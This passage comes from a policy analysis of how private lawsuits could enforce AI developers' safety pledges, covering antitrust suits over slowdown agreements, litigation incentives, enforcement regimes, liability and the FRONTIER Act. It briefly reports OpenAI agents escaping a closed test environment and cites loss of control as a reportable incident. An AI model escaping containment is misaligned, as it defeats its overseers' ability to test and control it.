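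OpenAI also paused training later that month. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a closed test environment. The subscribers could argue that OpenAI paused because of the agreement, and OpenAI could answer that it had its own urgent reason to stop. Even if the subscribers prove there was an agreement, they will have to estimate how good the models would have been without it.

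A good motive may not be a legal defence for the developers. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that an industry cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The developers would have a better defence if they had agreed only on a common safety test, because courts often accept industry standards that help buyers. An agreement about the pace of development is much more like the engineers' ban.

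The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the suit as pro-safety. He argues that AI could escape human control if private deals between profit-seeking companies determine how safe it is. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but neither looked likely in September. President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

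The case was at its earliest stage when Huamani reported it on 19 September. The companies had not responded, and the judge had not decided whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers. Some of them may never get a trial, because OpenAI's terms of use send most disputes to private arbitration. Microsoft recently failed to force ChatGPT users into arbitration in another antitrust suit, but the judge dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

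This kind of suit threatens only some safety pledges. A developer can safely hold back a model on its own, as Anthropic decided to do in November, because antitrust law generally leaves a company free to decide when to release its products. A promise to slow down if rivals do the same is much riskier, as is the pledge in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to building artificial general intelligence. If OpenAI kept the charter pledge, its subscribers could sue it for making a deal with a competitor.

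### Who pays and who gains

The earlier rule for when a plaintiff sues gives a different answer for each group, because each has a different source of money.

| Plaintiffs | Who would pay | Who would gain | What a win would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured users and families | OpenAI and any insurers | The plaintiffs and their lawyers, and future users if ChatGPT becomes safer | How chatbots treat vulnerable people |
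| Nonprofits | The five developers, through lost business and legal fees | The public if the risk falls, and rivals the order does not cover | Whether the five may develop new models |
| Subscribers | The four developers | The plaintiffs' lawyers, and subscribers by a small amount each | Whether developers dare to agree on a slowdown |

Injured users sue for damages, and their lawyers take a share. Suppose a family has a 30% chance of winning $10 million, and its lawyers would keep 40%. The lawyers' expected fee is $1.2 million. They would turn the case down if it cost them $1.5 million, but might accept it if they could share the work with lawyers in 32 similar cases and spend only $500,000. Because larger damages bring larger fees, lawyers choose cases with serious injuries, so these suits are less likely than Proposition 65 notices to concern trivial breaches. But injured users' suits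 can't address a developer's failure to run a test if nobody was hurt as a result.

For the nonprofits, *R* is zero because they have asked for an order, not money. If they win, a judge could make the companies pay the nonprofits' legal fees. If the case costs $3 million and has a 5% chance of success, the expected repayment is $150,000. For the suit to be worth its cost, *G* has to cover the other $2.85 million, probably through public attention and pressure for new laws. The suit can therefore make sense for the nonprofits even if they expect to lose. It only partly fits the definition of a strategic suit, because the nonprofits do want safer conduct, though not the conduct the companies promised.

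The subscribers have little at stake. If the slowdown made a $240 annual subscription worth 5% less, each subscriber would lose $12 a year. With triple damages, a class of ten million could win $360 million for a single year. Lawyers who received a quarter would earn $90 million, and each subscriber would get $27. The lawyers would therefore find the case worthwhile even with a small chance of success.

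Each developer could owe more than its own share of the damages, because companies that join an illegal agreement are each liable for the whole amount, and one that pays cannot make the others contribute. A developer considering a joint safety commitment would therefore have to count the damages that its rivals' customers could claim, as well as those its own customers could claim.

The nonprofits' and subscribers' suits could also conflict. If the five developers settled with the nonprofits by jointly agreeing to pause, subscribers could attack the settlement as another agreement between competitors. A pause that a judge ordered after a trial would be easier to defend, because the companies would not have chosen it together.

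## What the cases imply for a right to sue over AI safety pledges

A legislature that wanted private parties to enforce AI safety pledges could borrow from several existing systems. The table compares seven of them, plus SB 53, under which only the state can sue a developer for violating its own framework.

| System | Clarity of the duty | Who holds the evidence | Who gets the money | Who screens suits | Measured effect on conduct |
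|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Usually clear for billing, less so for broken contract terms | Employees and other insiders | The government, with 15% to 30% for the relator | The Justice Department, which can take over or end a suit | Medicare spending on the disputed practice fell in three of four case studies |
| Clean Water Act | Very clear: numerical limits | The polluter, which must report it publicly | The Treasury, the plaintiff's lawyers and local projects | The government can sue first but cannot end a suit | None measured |
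| False patent marking, until 2011 | Clear | Anyone | Half to the plaintiff, half to the government | Nobody before filing | None measured |
| Proposition 65 | Clear list of chemicals, disputed exposure levels | Anyone with access to a laboratory | Mostly the plaintiff's lawyers | The attorney general, who can object but not end a suit | Exposure to some listed chemicals fell, but the part due to suits is unknown |
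| Lanham Act | Clear only for specific claims | Rivals and the advertiser | The rival that sues | Nobody before filing | None measured |
| German warning letters | Clear for missing notices | Anyone who visits the website | The sender and its lawyers | Nobody before the letter goes out | None measured |
| UCL, until 2004 | Broad | Press reports and company records | Customers, and lawyers through fees and settlements | Nobody before filing | None measured |
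| SB 53 | Depends on what the developer promises | The developer | The state | The attorney general alone decides whether to sue | None measured |

### What the comparison can show

Only the research on the False Claims Act found that misconduct fell relative to a comparison group. Under that law, insiders supply much of the evidence, private plaintiffs who succeed get paid, and the Justice Department can stop a weak case. These features occur together, so the research cannot show which of them matters. Most of the estimated savings also came from one type of hospital fraud.

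The table cannot establish that any feature improves compliance, because only one of the eight systems has a good measurement. Suits marked "none measured" may still have had an effect.

The cases show more clearly how a right to sue fails than how it succeeds. False patent marking law and the old version of California's Unfair Competition Law let people sue without having been harmed, made violations easy to find, threatened defendants with large costs and had no public official to screen the suits. Both attracted lawyers looking for quick settlements over trivial breaches, until Congress and California's voters ended such suits. Proposition 65 shares most of these features and also produces many trivial notices, although the attorney general reviews them. Screening evidently helps, but not enough to offset the effect of paying people to pursue trivial breaches.

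### The case against suits by uninjured plaintiffs

Goldberg and Hansen make the most direct argument against private enforcement in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank. They want only government lawyers to enforce AI rules, and would limit private suits to people who have been injured. Both work at Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that mainly defends companies.

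Their best evidence is an Illinois law that lets people claim $1,000 for each violation when a company collects biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, without proper disclosure. In 2019 the state's highest court held that plaintiffs did not have to show any harm beyond the violation. There were 9 cases in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after and more than 200 in the next. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion because about 9,500 employees had scanned their fingerprints every working day.

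White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, much less than the damages it had faced, and in 2024 Illinois changed the law so that repeated scans of one person count as a single violation. Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study in which plaintiffs received $506 on average and their lawyers $11.5 million. These figures compare one person's payment with the lawyers' total. In a class of 50,000 people, $506 each would come to $25.3 million, more than twice the lawyers' fees.

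The paper also leaves out the law's successes. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had built a huge database of faces from photographs online, settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union under the Illinois law. It agreed to stop selling access to the database to most private companies in the United States. That is a clear change in conduct, and it came from the kind of suit the paper opposes. (One of the paper's other examples is misplaced. It lists a suit over the length of Subway's sandwiches among those that led Californians to pass Proposition 64 in 2004, but the sandwich dispute dates from 2013.)

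The Illinois experience is still a good reason to be careful about how a law counts violations. If a developer with 100 million users owed each of them $1,000 for one skipped test, it would owe $100 billion. The developer would have to settle almost any claim, however weak. A penalty for each skipped test, rather than for each user, would avoid this.

### Suing over harm or over a missing test

Some proposals would let people sue AI developers only after a disaster. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for states called *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. The bill would make a developer strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims could sue alone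 or as a class, and the developer could not force them into arbitration. The state attorney general could also seek penalties.

This bill would do little to enforce pledges. A developer would have to pay if its model killed 100 people, whether or not it had kept its promises, and would owe nothing for skipping every promised test if no catastrophe followed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, another model bill, gives testing a larger role. It would classify advanced AI models as products, and a court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether the developer's testing had been reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. A skipped test would therefore help an injured person win. The bill would also make developers keep their test results and incident reports for at least six years after a model's release. If relevant records were missing,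 the court could infer that they would have counted against the developer.

A law on safety pledges could usefully copy the rule on records by requiring developers to keep a dated record of each promised test. A plaintiff could then ask for the record and would have strong evidence of a breach if the developer couldn't produce it.

A serious objection to liability is that it can make developers less willing to look for risks. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* explains that a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that its model can cause harm and that it knew this. A plaintiff can use the evidence of harm to prove causation and the evidence of knowledge to seek punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the defendant. Makers of cars and chemicals face a similar temptation not to look, but regulators can require them to test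 their products or report dangers. Ramakrishnan argues that the temptation is stronger for AI developers because no comparable regulator oversees them.

Liability can even favour a riskier way of releasing a model. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can run the model privately, and the victims may never prove which model the criminal used.

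Damages also deter less when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A company already facing ruin might also take more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

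Ramakrishnan suggests several partial remedies, including extra damages when a developer that injured someone had failed to investigate and disclose the harm or to employ independent evaluators. But Ramakrishnan concludes that liability will always discourage some investigation, so the law should require developers to investigate risks and let independent experts check their work. In 2024, Ramakrishnan had argued that it might be too early for such regulation, but changed position because dangerous capabilities were emerging.

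These arguments rest on incentives and on experience with other dangerous products, not on measurements of what AI developers do. They also concern suits over injuries. A right to sue over a missing test would partly reverse the incentive to avoid testing, because a developer would be liable for skipping a promised test, whatever the test might have found. But injured people could still use a bad result in court, so a developer might run an easy test to keep its promise, or not promise a test at all.

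### Which breaches to cover

Courts can most easily enforce duties to publish a safety report when a model comes out, to run a named test before release, and to report an incident by a deadline. A judge can usually decide from documents whether the developer did these things.

It is much harder to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold or whether its safeguards are good enough. Even with access to private data, METR could not say for sure whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold, and a court would struggle to do better. Suits over such judgments would also give developers a reason to deny that their models were dangerous, as Karnofsky worried binding thresholds would. Auditors and regulators are better placed to question these judgments.

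Even a simple duty needs careful wording. A developer that had promised to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons might keep its promise by giving an early version 20 easy questions. To prevent this, a law could require each framework to specify the test, the version of the model to be tested and a deadline before release. The framework should state any conditions just as explicitly, to avoid another dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

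The definition of an incident matters just as much. According to the state, SB 53's definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident and doesn't require death or injury. The bill would probably have covered OpenAI's escaped agents.

Not every factual breach deserves a lawsuit. A small fixed penalty with no bounty would be enough for a safety report that appears a week late.

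### Who should be able to sue

Employees are the best candidates to sue over skipped tests because they are the most likely to know about them. They should be paid for suing, since they risk their careers by doing so. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation but offers them no reward. A reward tied to the size of the penalty could tempt an employee to wait while the penalty grew, so the law should pay only the first person to report a breach, as the False Claims Act generally does.

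Nonprofits can check whether a developer published a report on time but usually not whether it ran a test. An independent audit could give them this information. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of whether each large developer had followed its framework, and would require the developer to publish the audit report with sensitive parts removed. Nonprofits could then use the auditor's finding as evidence, as they use a factory's discharge reports under the Clean Water Act. Nonprofits often sue for publicity or to change policy, so repaying their legal costs may be enough to encourage strong cases.

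Any plaintiff may struggle to find an expert witness. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. Their organisations also need the developers' permission to examine new models, and an expert who testified against a company could lose that access. A clear audit finding or a missing record would make a case depend less on expert opinion.

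Rivals know the technology but gain from delaying a competitor, and the record of their antitrust suits is discouraging. A legislature could instead let a rival send its evidence to the attorney general, who would decide whether to act. Some good cases would then never reach court, especially when a safer developer spotted a competitor's false claim. But rivals could still sue under the Lanham Act if they had lost sales because of the claim.

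A rule letting anyone sue would be the easiest to write but also the easiest to abuse. Most such suits would fail in federal court unless Congress let people sue in the government's name, so the rule is a more realistic option for states.

### Notice and time to correct a breach

Giving the developer notice before a suit can produce compliance without a trial. Goldberg and Hansen cite California's consumer privacy law, under which the attorney general told companies what they were doing wrong and gave them time to fix it. In 2021 he reported that 75% of the notified companies had come into compliance. That is encouraging, but nobody compared these companies with similar ones that had received no notice. By then, Californians had already voted to end the companies' automatic right to correct violations, starting in 2023.

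Giving a developer time to correct a violation works well for a missing report, because the public still gets the document it was owed. It works less well for a skipped test. If a developer releases an untested model on 1 March, receives a notice on 1 June and completes the test on 31 July, people will have used an untested model for five months. If the late test cancelled the penalty, a developer could skip every test and run one only after receiving a notice.

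A better rule would let a prompt correction stop the penalty from growing but not cancel the amount already owed. In federal court, an ordinary nonprofit probably could not collect that amount, because the Supreme Court's *Steel Company* ruling bars citizens from suing for penalties over violations that have ended. Someone suing in the government's name would not have this problem.

Some notices should also stay confidential at first, as suits under the False Claims Act do. A public notice that nobody has tested whether a model can help with biological weapons could attract people who want that help.

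### Who can stop a suit

Goldberg and Hansen argue that government lawyers usually investigate first and sue later, while private lawyers do the opposite. A public gatekeeper could combine the two approaches by examining each private claim before the developer had to spend much defending against it. The workload should be manageable, since only about a dozen companies have published AI safety frameworks. By comparison, California's attorney general receives about 5,000 Proposition 65 notices a year, sent to businesses of every kind.

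It is harder to decide how much power to give the gatekeeper. An official who can only object will sometimes lose, as happened with Proposition 65 settlements, but one who can end any suit might protect a favoured developer. The Justice Department's attempt to end the pollution suit against xAI and California's interest in keeping OpenAI in the state give some reason for that worry.

One compromise would let the attorney general take over a suit or ask a judge to dismiss it, giving public reasons. To dismiss it, the judge would have to find that the claim was weak or that continuing would cause specific harm, such as exposing security secrets. This would work better in a state law than a federal one, because limiting the president's control would invite a constitutional challenge.

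### What the plaintiff would gain

Suppose a developer skips a promised test and a plaintiff considers suing. In this example, with illustrative numbers, the penalty is $1 million and the plaintiff would keep 25% of it. The chance of winning is 40% and the suit would cost $500,000.

The expected bounty is 40% of $250,000, or $100,000. After paying $500,000 in legal costs, the plaintiff can expect to lose $400,000, so it will sue only if it has something else to gain, such as publicity or damage to a rival. If a losing developer had to repay the plaintiff's legal costs, the plaintiff would still bear them in the 60% of cases it lost. Its expected cost would be $300,000, three times the expected bounty.

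A penalty of $10 million would raise the expected bounty to $1 million and make the suit profitable even without fee shifting:

| Penalty | Developer repays costs if it loses | Expected bounty | Expected cost | Expected result | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | $100,000 | $500,000 | −$400,000 | Cannot break even |
| $1 million | Yes | $100,000 | $300,000 | −$200,000 | 67% |
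| $10 million | No | $1 million | $500,000 | +$500,000 | 20% |
| $10 million | Yes | $1 million | $300,000 | +$700,000 | 17% |

With the larger penalty and fee shifting, even a plaintiff who has only a one-in-five chance of winning can expect a profit. The smaller penalty would discourage that plaintiff but reward one with strong evidence. If an audit finding raised the chance of winning from 40% to 80%, the suit would be worth $100,000 to the plaintiff even with a $1 million penalty. Better evidence is therefore a safer choice than a much larger bounty, because it can encourage strong cases without encouraging weak ones.

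As well as offering a bounty that attracts a plaintiff, the law must set a penalty that deters the developer. If releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million, a 40% chance of paying $10 million will not persuade the developer to wait. A court order would matter more, because a judge could require the developer to run the missing test within, say, 30 days and to restrict the model if it didn't. Plaintiffs who could obtain only such an order and their legal costs would still lose $300,000 on average in this example, so most of them would be advocacy organisations.

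A sensible combination would pay a bounty to employees who revealed a skipped test and let nonprofits recover only their costs. Penalties for serious breaches could rise with the developer's revenue, while the bounty would be capped. That would give large companies more to fear without giving lawyers an equally large incentive to bring weak claims.

### Preventing developers from promising less

A right to enforce pledges gives developers a reason to make fewer of them. OpenAI and Anthropic already chose weaker documents to satisfy SB 53, and private suits would probably make developers more tempted to do the same.

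A law can reduce it by setting a minimum. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year. The frameworks would have to cover risk thresholds, outside assessment, protection of model weights and decisions about using models inside the company. Much would depend on how strict these requirements were. A rule requiring developers to explain how they use outside testers would be far weaker than one requiring an outside test before every major release.

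Unless the new rules prevented it, a developer could still weaken its framework just before a release and publish the reason up to 30 days later, as SB 53 allows. A legislature could close this gap by requiring a 60-day wait before any change that weakens a promise takes effect. Developers would reply that they sometimes need to replace a bad test quickly, so the law could allow an immediate change if an independent expert agreed that the new test was at least as good.

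Ramakrishnan suggests another way to set a minimum. If a developer caused a catastrophe after failing to use a safety measure that a comparable company had adopted, it could owe extra damages and its directors could be personally liable. When one developer kept a safety promise, others would then be under pressure to do the same, even if they had never made that promise. But these penalties would apply only after a catastrophe that the missing measure might have prevented.

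### Certification in exchange for protection from suits

A legislature could also protect developers from suits if they let an independent body inspect their safety work. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have given developers certified by a state-approved private organisation a defence against claims for injuries their models caused. Goldberg and Hansen similarly argue that a company that follows the law should have complete protection, and criticise Colorado for offering only a presumption that a plaintiff can overcome.

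This would reward developers for accepting inspection and could reduce their fear that every test result would help a plaintiff. But a developer would keep its protection even if the inspector had missed something, and an inspector that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, by contrast, following a regulation or an industry standard would not by itself defeat a claim.

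The FRONTIER Act would create licensed inspectors for the largest developers, but the protection it offers is mainly for the inspectors. According to PolicyRisk's summary, they would have broad immunity, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The bill tries to keep them honest through licensing. They would have to show they were independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice.

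For safety pledges, a narrower exchange of certification for legal protection would make more sense. If a licensed inspector certified that a developer had run a promised test, nobody could sue over that test unless the developer had misled the inspector. The certificate would not protect the developer from claims over other broken promises or injuries caused by its model.

### What Congress is considering

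The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Its sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general could seek it, as could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive developers' reports. The summary does not mention a right for private people to sue a developer for breaking its framework, and without one they could not collect any of the penalty.

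The bill would also block new state duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. If Congress overrode SB 53's duties, adding a private right of action to SB 53 would give plaintiffs nothing to enforce. A state might try to let its residents sue over the federal duties instead, but developers would argue that Congress had left enforcement of those duties to public officials.

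Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an earlier draft in June that would have overridden more state law. Capitol Releases reports that the sponsors narrowed the draft's effect on state law over the next seven weeks. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft because of that effect, endorsed the new version.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, a federal power to block unsafe releases and an override of state AI laws. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators had published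 no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether private individuals could sue over the duty.

Another proposal would make private suits easier, but only for people who have suffered harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat drafted a bill to help them claim damages from AI developers. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

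Even if the FRONTIER Act passed, some private suits under state law would probably survive. The bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so a customer who lost money because of a false safety claim could still try to sue under the UCL. It would also preserve the states' rules for their own purchases. California could therefore require safety tests in its contracts with AI developers, and an employee could sue under the state's False Claims Act if a developer lied about running them.
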